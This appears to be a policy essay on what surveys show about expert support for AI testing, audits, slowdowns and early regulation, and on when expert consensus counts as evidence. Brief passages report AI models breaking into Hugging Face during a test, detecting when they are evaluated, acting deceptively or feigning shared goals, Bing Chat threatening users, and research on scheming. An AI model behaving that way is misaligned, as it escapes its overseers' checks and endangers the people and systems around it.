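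The strongest agreement on testing and audits comes from governance experts. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, surveyed people from AI companies, universities and civil society about what companies trying to build AGI ought to do. They invited 92 people and received 51 replies, a 55% response. Respondents rated 50 practices and on average agreed with all of them. Agreement reached 98% for five:

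- assessing a model's risks before release
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- letting third parties audit it
- restricting how customers may use it
- red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

This is close to a consensus, but among a small group whom the researchers had selected as leading experts. The statements were also about what companies should do, and an expert can think that a responsible company would hire outside auditors but still oppose a law requiring every company to do so. Agreement with all 50 practices is another reason for caution, because respondents did not have to choose among them or say how much delay each was worth.

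The 25 researchers interviewed about automating AI research showed a similar pattern. Almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency, which leave a company free to proceed, but they split over whether regulators should set red lines, which would stop the company.

In the UCL survey, two thirds of respondents wanted developers to be accountable for what their AI systems do once in use. Liability isn't one of the six measures because courts impose it after harm occurs, though the prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful beforehand. Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey didn't define the term, but if it means that anyone can download a model, regulators have no practical way to withdraw it after release. Many respondents evidently support both accountability for developers and a form of release that would make one kind of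 prevention harder.

Surveys that ask about "regulation" in general tell us little about which measures experts support. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a Pew Research Center study of 1,013 AI experts, which found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation. A respondent who wants more regulation might have any of the last five measures in mind, or a copyright rule. None of these results measures support for letting a regulator block a release, even though some frontier AI proposals in Congress would create that power.

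### Faster or slower?

Researchers disagree much more about how fast AI should progress. ESPAI's 2023 respondents chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% chose the current rate, and 38% chose a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower".

The organisers told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind a rival cannot explain why so few wanted to slow down. In late 2023, most of these researchers did not think slower progress would be better for humanity, even if everybody slowed down together.

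A second result comes from a survey that the press covered in April 2025. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. This is the same survey in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Both accounts describe a University College London (UCL) team's survey of 4,260 researchers, 51% of whom considered AGI inevitable. Citing the 3% and the "four in ten" as findings from separate surveys would therefore count the same people twice.

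Tech Brew labelled the result "Slow down", which overstates the answers. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". A researcher who likes the current pace, or who wants one extra month of testing before each release, should disagree with that statement. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of opposition to developing AI as fast as possible than of support for slowing down. About three in ten respondents took neither side. In the open question about respondents' greatest worry, 1.6% of answers were about the speed of development and 1.0% were about progress stalling.

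The UCL data show that a group's concern about AI risk does not reliably predict how fast it wants AI developed. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are differences between groups, so the researchers who were worried and those who wanted rapid development may be different people.

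### The survey reported in November 2026

Only one recent result suggests majority support for a slowdown. On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported in Digital Journal that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Searches of news sites, research archives and the wider web did not find the original report, so its authors, sample size, response rate and exact wording are unknown. The respondents could be several thousand randomly chosen conference authors or a hundred people at a safety workshop, and the result would mean very different things in each case.

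Combining "slowing" with "stopping" is a problem even if the sample was good. If the total was 55%, it could be that 50% wanted to slow down and 5% wanted to stop, or the other way round. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. A combined category would have hidden that distinction.

If a majority of researchers favoured slower AI progress in 2026, that would not prove they had changed their minds since ESPAI's 2023 survey, in which 35% did. "Slower" means slower than the current rate, which has gone up since then. If every 2023 respondent still wanted the same speed as before, the 27% who were content with the 2023 speed would now want AI to slow down, bringing the total to 62%. Survey designers could avoid this problem by asking about a fixed rate, such as how much more computing power companies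 should be allowed to use for training each year.

This survey deserves little weight until someone produces the original. It is a reason to repeat the ESPAI question, but it should not be the main evidence for claiming that researchers now want a slowdown.

### The answers side by side

A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence described here, which another survey may well fill.

| Measure | AI researchers | Governance experts, 2023 | National security practitioners, 2026 |
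|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | 70% want it prioritised more (ESPAI, 2023) | Agree on average that a significant share of company staff should work on safety | – |
| Disclosure and testing | Majority for reviewing research before publication (2019) | 98% for risk assessments and tests of dangerous capabilities | – |
| Outside audits | – | 98% | – |
| Power to block a release | – | – | – |
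| Slowing | 35% slower, 38% faster (ESPAI, 2023); 40% against maximum speed, 29% for it (UCL, 2024) | Agree on average that a company should pause if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 32% lean toward safety over speed, 29% toward speed |
| A halt | More than half for "slowing or stopping" combined (Sandle, 2026, original not found) | – | – |

Adding the columns would be misleading because the groups answered different questions. For instance, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to weigh speed against safety in general, and someone who leans toward safety may want better tests but no change of pace.

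The well-supported answers are near the top of the table, where measures burden developers least. The evidence in the lower rows is too thin to show that experts reject more burdensome measures. ESPAI and UCL show that experts are divided over the speed of AI development, not that they oppose slowing it, and there is hardly any evidence on outright bans or a regulator's veto. The governance experts' support for a pause after a dangerous finding also suggests that a restriction becomes more popular when it is conditional.

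### Why the answer may depend on rivals

The most important condition is what other companies and countries do. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that companies and countries are "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

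Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. In a simple version, two companies can each slow down or race, and each company's result gets a score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Company A's score comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. An employee of A can therefore oppose slowing alone and support slowing jointly without contradiction.

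The dilemma holds only if a company gains by racing while its rival slows. Someone who thinks the winner might lose control of its own system would give that outcome a lower score, say 2.5 instead of 4. A then does best by slowing if B slows (3 against 2.5), but still does best by racing if B races. With the original scores, an agreement needs penalties because each company is tempted to cheat. With the lower score, neither company wants to cheat if it is sure the other is slowing, so a reliable way to check may be enough.

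Nobody knows which set of scores is closer to the truth. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the similar choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. He argues that people do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about how such a process would probably turn out. Experts who answer a survey question about slowing have to guess both those outcomes and what their rivals will do.

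In public statements, support for a slowdown also depends on what rivals do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Axios quoted a US Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is an objection to pausing alone, and it doesn't show whether the official would want a pause that China joined. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, lists the US government's own reluctance as an obstacle, alongside competition and geopolitics.

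A survey about slowing AI development can produce very different results if it doesn't specify whether rivals would slow down too. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 10 would support slowing even if their country did it alone, 45 would support it only if rivals slowed too, and 45 would oppose it in both cases. A researcher asks them, "Should frontier AI development slow down?" If the experts whose support depends on rivals imagine their country acting alone, 10% of the 100 say yes. If they imagine a global agreement, 55% do. The same opinions could therefore lead to the headline "experts reject slowdown" or "majority of experts back slowdown".

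### Putting the condition in the question

A good question would say what "slowing" means, who has to do it and whether anyone can check. For example:

*Would you support or oppose a law under which each company may double the computing power of its largest training run no more than once a year, if the law applied:*

1. *only in the United States, while companies elsewhere carried on as they are?*
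2. *in the United States and allied countries, but not in China?*
3. *in every country with frontier developers, including China, with inspections likely to catch most violations?*

Researchers should ask about a halt in a separate question with the same three versions. If they give each version to a random third of the sample, the differences between the groups will show how much the condition matters. If they ask everyone all three versions, they can also count the people who change their answer, but some may adjust later answers to look consistent.

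*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, conducted on an internet forum, is an informal model for asking about specific measures. It lists a pause by one country and a global pause as separate options, along with pauses that would begin only after a particular event, such as a major disaster or unemployment above about 20%. Forum readers choose whether to vote, so the results are weak evidence of expert opinion, but the options are more precise than anything in ESPAI or the UCL survey.

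Another approach is to ask people what they would do themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying researchers at AI companies about the circumstances in which they would act on their concerns, then inviting them to sign a conditional pledge. Signatories would commit to slowing capabilities research through a step that required personal sacrifice, but only once the pledge's conditions were met. Because no one would have to act alone, the pledge could reveal support among people who are now afraid to go first. Signing it would also be more convincing than signing an ordinary letter, since signatories might actually have to make that sacrifice.

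A survey meant to inform an international agreement would need respondents in more than one country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests asking experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which ways to address them are most promising. It predicts that their answers would currently conflict, with no clear majority, but that views will converge as the risks become more apparent. Even a divided result would be useful if it showed that Chinese and American experts accept the same measure under the same condition. Their agreement would not bind either government, but it would test the common assumption that the other side has no interest in slowing down.

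## Why experts who agree on the risk disagree about acting early

Two experts can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still disagree about whether to do anything about it yet. Many arguments about early action rely on the same rule from cost-benefit analysis, often without stating it. The rule is to adopt a measure if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the measure, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the measure, in the same units as L.

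Suppose L is 1,000 and C is 5. The lowest p that justifies the measure is C / (r × L):

- If the measure removes a fifth of the risk: 5 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 2.5%
- If it removes a fiftieth of the risk: 5 / (0.02 × 1,000) = 25%

Someone who puts the risk at 5% therefore supports the measure that removes a fifth of it and rejects the one that removes a fiftieth. Two people who both say 5% will also disagree about a single measure if one thinks r is 0.2 and the other 0.02. ESPAI's extinction questions cover only p, so we cannot tell from the answers which measures the respondents would support.

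The value of r often depends on what rivals do, and it can be negative. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason for the change was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, which could put less responsible developers in the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that is right, pausing while rivals continue adds to the risk, and no estimate of p would justify it.

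People also disagree about C. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A safety researcher may consider that cheap, while an investor may see it as spending a fifth more on computing for the same product.

### The case for acting early

Regulators usually learn from failures. For example, they introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading may have helped send share prices plunging. This approach works if society can still write and enforce rules after the failure, which would be impossible after human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

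A clean record is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare and severe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Its nine earlier successes had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine launches safely 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

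Institutions are also slow to build. Winter and Bullock assume in *Radical Optionality* that governments take so long to develop the capacity to govern AI well that they may run out of time if they wait for certainty. For example, if a regulator needs three years to hire experts and obtain legal powers, and clear evidence of danger arrives two years before the harm, a government that waits for the evidence won't have a working regulator until a year after the harm.

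Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for proof. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, and it is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, because AI models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

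The precautionary principle is one response to the dilemma. It holds that governments should act decisively against a potentially catastrophic risk even without scientific certainty about its nature or size. Unlike the decision rule, it doesn't need an estimate of p. Winter and Bullock object that strict early rules could delay AI's benefits and drive its development to countries with less oversight. They also point out that a principle based on uncertainty about the risk gives little guidance on what to regulate.

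### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against restrictive early action is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

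Narayanan and Kapoor argue that p is low partly because society adopts technology slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, so a system that follows instructions so literally that it is dangerous should fail long before it has much power.

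This part of the argument has weakened since 2025. The two researchers expected risks to come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had deployed them for real work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also note that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their confidence about misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers.

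The rest of their argument concerns r and C, so it can persuade people who think p is high. Their main target is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, through licences or bans on open-weight models, for example. They make four objections:

- **It removes little risk.** The knowledge needed to build AI is widespread, and nothing about it is as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.
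- **It concentrates power.** If a few companies control the best models, many products will share the same weaknesses, much as worms spread across computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.
- **It sacrifices benefits.** The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.
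- **It tends to grow.** As capable models become cheaper to build, the same limit requires more surveillance and stricter controls.

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* accepts that people could misuse AI and that AI systems could act against human interests, but argues that governments are badly placed to deal with either danger. It argues that many government rules against misuse would be costly, partly because governments tend to protect small, well-organised groups over everyone else. In its view, no government will seriously consider rules against misaligned AI, and governments have little incentive to care about the problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* objects that resources are limited and other harms from AI are more urgent.

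Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. In cybersecurity, this means paying people to report security flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find their own. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. Governments would take all these steps before an AI disaster, so resilience is a form of preemptive mitigation. Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restrictions therefore doesn't make them opponents of early action.

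Resilience works best against harms that leave most of society functioning. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but society may not recover from a permanent loss of control. Two experts with the same p can therefore disagree about resilience if one mainly fears criminals and the other AI systems that escape control. The two researchers acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, and that resilience requires many government agencies to cooperate, which the United States does poorly.

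People with opposite views of the technology can also support similar policies. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West cannot risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

One compromise is to agree now on what to do if a specified danger appears. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes how a developer or regulator can commit to having certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards are not ready.

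His main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through building a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting such help. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

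To test whether a model could help amateurs build a weapon, evaluators use harmless substitutes for the hardest steps, or easier tasks such as answering biology questions, because a real attempt would be unsafe. A model that fails the easier tasks is probably far from the dangerous capability. The tests leave room for error, so Karnofsky suggests triggering the safeguards when a model seems to be getting close.

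According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the approach could appeal both to people who expect the danger soon and to people who doubt it will ever come. Extending the decision rule shows why. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 and removes a fifth of the risk, L is 1,000, and testing costs 0.1. A sceptic and a worried expert agree that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a model gains the dangerous capability. The sceptic puts the chance that any model will gain it at 2%, which makes p 0.5%, while the worried expert puts it at 40%, which makes p 10%. The table gives the expected benefit minus the expected cost.

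| | Safeguard now | Safeguard if triggered, tests always work | Safeguard if triggered, tests miss half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | −4 | +0.8 | +0.35 |
| Worried expert | +15 | +17.9 | +8.9 |

The sceptic rejects the safeguard now but accepts the conditional version, because they think the safeguard will probably never be needed. The worried expert also prefers the conditional version if the tests always work, but would rather act now if the tests miss half the cases. A conditional commitment therefore lets people set aside their disagreement about p, but only if they trust the tests.

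Companies' experience with their own commitments reveals two more problems. The first is that when reaching a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, a company has a reason not to report reaching it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for revising its policy. Karnofsky supported the revision, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Having outsiders run the tests would reduce the incentive to hide results, but it would not solve the second problem, which is that rivals without such commitments can move ahead.

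A company can also rewrite its rules just as they start to matter. In 2024 OpenAI's framework called for a pause in further development if a model reached "critical" capability. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level in cybersecurity, and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI responded by adding stronger safeguards, and it released the model two days later. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI changed its rules because it had learned something or because the old ones had become inconvenient.

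*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what triggers people would have chosen in 2020. One of its examples is a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done this or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The argument depends on guessing what people would have agreed to, and they might also have insisted on evidence of real damage, but it shows how easily people get used to a warning sign they never wrote down.

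A stricter approach requires developers to show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error). Under a strict version of this requirement, inconclusive tests would stop work that an if-then commitment would allow to continue. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases like those used in aviation.

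### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Almost everyone wants AI policy to rest on evidence, but people disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* observed that many people who used such language doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks, and implied that laws should ignore those risks until researchers knew more.

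*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, replies that demanding proof first can amount to delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". It also found that five of the seventeen researchers who wanted a high standard of evidence for highly committal policies had ties to for-profit companies that their article did not disclose.

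The tobacco comparison shows that a call for more evidence can serve a company's interests, but not that the call is wrong. Tobacco was already killing large numbers of people, whereas no one has yet seen an AI system cause the kind of catastrophe the most worried experts fear. The comparison fits best where companies can see a danger that outsiders cannot.

AI companies control much of the relevant evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most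 useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. A government that waits for companies to volunteer evidence may therefore wait a long time.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, much like a ban on a food ingredient, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, much like a nutrition label requirement. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

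Some critics fear that reporting rules would lead to heavier regulation. The three researchers reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that more regulation was needed, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer to people who object to learning more, but a weaker one to people who expect officials to misuse what they learn.

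Rules that produce evidence have unusually broad appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as "no regret" policies that help whether or not their view of AI is correct. Winter and Bullock also want governments to build expertise and flexible legal powers before deciding how much to regulate. LawAI argues for this approach partly because it sees a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. But unless a law also specifies a response, a government could receive excellent reports of a growing danger and still do nothing.

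### What the decision rule leaves out

A very large L can make the rule justify almost any measure. In the first example, a measure that removed a fiftieth of the risk was worth taking only if p was at least 25%. If L is a billion instead of 1,000, perhaps because it includes all the people who would never be born, the threshold falls to one in four million. Winter and Bullock come close to justifying almost any measure when they write that "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" would be worth doing for governments that take transformative AI seriously. They propose modest measures, but the same reasoning could support a permanent police state if it slightly reduced the risk.

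A huge L also magnifies the effect of mistakes about r. If a measure might slightly increase the risk, for example by driving research into secret laboratories, the case against it under the rule is as strong as the case for it would otherwise be. The result then depends on whether r is slightly above or below zero, which may be impossible to know.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model. Their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection is strong against treating any single p as a measurement but weaker against comparing options, because a government that does nothing is also relying on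 a judgement that the risk is small enough to accept.

The rule also ignores who pays and who benefits. It treats a cost of 5 the same whether it is spread over all taxpayers or bankrupts one small company. Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on releasing models burden the companies that make useful tools for harm that criminals do. People who will never own shares in an AI company could reply that they bear part of the risk while others take most of the profit.

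Consent raises a similar problem, because neither side can claim that everyone has agreed to its preferred level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But developers who risk a catastrophe also impose their beliefs on others, many of whom could reasonably reject them.

The rule, applied once, also ignores the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, L is 1,000 and C is 5. A government thinks p is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, and expects to find out which within a year. On average p is 5%, so the expected benefit of acting now is 5, exactly equal to the cost. If the government waits, it can avoid paying for a useless measure:

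- If p turns out to be 0%, it does nothing and gains 0.
- If p turns out to be 10%, it acts and gains 10 − 5 = 5.

Waiting is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 0 for acting now. But if a year's delay destroys half of the measure's benefit, the second result falls to 5 − 5 = 0, and so does the value of waiting. If the delay destroys more than half, it will be too late to act by the time the government knows it should have.

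How quickly the opportunity to act early disappears depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio replies that such benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check, and that AI agents have done badly when they had to design and redirect research themselves. Someone persuaded by Naam or Salvaggio can wait longer to act than someone who expects the loop to speed up, even if both think a catastrophe is equally likely in the end.

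### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

People can disagree about how the world works, including p, r and the time available, or about values such as fairness and consent. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters in arguments about AI. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

The study used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model compared their work and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions, and value judgements. They also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker had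 left unstated.

Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They used models to compare arguments from opposite sides in 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as true contradictions. The models then searched each pair for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved all their others. The expected shares in the table assume that speakers disagree about each type of premise in proportion to how often they use it.

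| Source of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. In one typical pair, Yann LeCun considered catastrophic risks manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought it impossible to control superintelligence permanently. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed at root about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

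Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as a real relationship. Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can help resolve disagreements about forecasts, and experiments can help resolve disagreements about cause and effect, but disputes over values need negotiation. Their results suggest that research could settle more of the argument about existential risk than people might expect from how bitter it is.

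The percentages describe arguments on one podcast, not the views of AI experts in general. Fridman chose the guests, and they may not have given their real reasons in public. The thousands of pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments the models had extracted, but they did not check how the models later classified the disagreements.

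The study also compared people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, not people who agreed on the danger but disagreed about a law. Values could matter much more in debates over legislation, where lawmakers have to decide who pays and whose freedom to limit. Applying the same method to testimony for and against a bill such as SB 1047 would help show whether they do.

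## Judging when expert agreement is evidence

Suppose a careful survey found that 90% of AI experts thought catastrophe likely enough to justify acting early. The survey would show what the experts believe, but not whether they are right. Agreement supports a claim only when experts would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. For example, if a thousand people believe something only because one teacher told them, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the teacher's word.

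The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may believe it on the strength of a scientific community's agreement if shared knowledge best explains that agreement. This means ruling out luck, shared bias, misleading evidence, and a decision to appear united for some other purpose.

Medical scientists, for example, wrongly agreed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, and largely ignored the correct theory that bacteria did. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies profited from patients who kept needing antacids. These influences were largely unrelated, but all favoured the same mistake.

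Experts can also appear to agree because they have chosen to hide their disagreements. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

### Three conditions, applied to AI

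Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus:

1. **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence.
2. **Several lines of evidence.** Different methods seem to point to the same conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing results that point elsewhere.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in their employers, sources of money, backgrounds and outlooks.

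A consensus can meet each condition to varying degrees. Miller argues that if it fails them, its members' agreement gives outsiders no additional reason to share their view. The view may still be correct, and the members may have excellent reasons for it.

Experts debating AI risk often lack shared standards. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two research communities that both want "aligned" AI. Safety researchers treat alignment mainly as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, treat it as a problem of justice. Both could endorse a call for more alignment research but want different projects funded. Experts also disagree about whether probability estimates for unprecedented events count as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, do not accept them. Experts share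 more standards on narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can find unknown software flaws without human help.

The second condition is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. Evidence of misuse comes from real crimes as well as laboratory tests, while most experiments on loss of control are designed by people who already know the theory. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a paper on "scheming", meaning AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group writes most of the studies and may read too much into the results, as researchers on ape language did fifty years ago. It treats the risk as serious and calls for more rigorous research.

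The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is more independent evidence, because nobody staged it to test a theory about loss of control. But it did not show that AI models could keep control of anything for long. A survey of forecasts, however large, mostly collects judgements about existing evidence, so it is not a further line of evidence in the same sense.

To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines that many kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The studies had seemed to support each other, but their shared funding now explains their agreement better than the possibility that passive smoking is harmless.

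Co-authorship is one measure of diversity in AI research. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The division may be less sharp than it appears, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by keywords, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

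This separation makes agreement between the two communities more valuable. A claim that both safety and ethics researchers accept has been tested against two sets of assumptions, while doubling the number of safety researchers who accept it would still test it against only one. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites critics who accuse AI safety of excluding people outside its ideological circle, but notes that the field has since broadened to include subjects such as technical governance.

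### What a thousand opinions are worth

Averaging the judgments of many experts helps because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the mistakes they share remain. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose n experts each give an estimate, and the variance of each expert's error is σ². If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is:

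σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent experts, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
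| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

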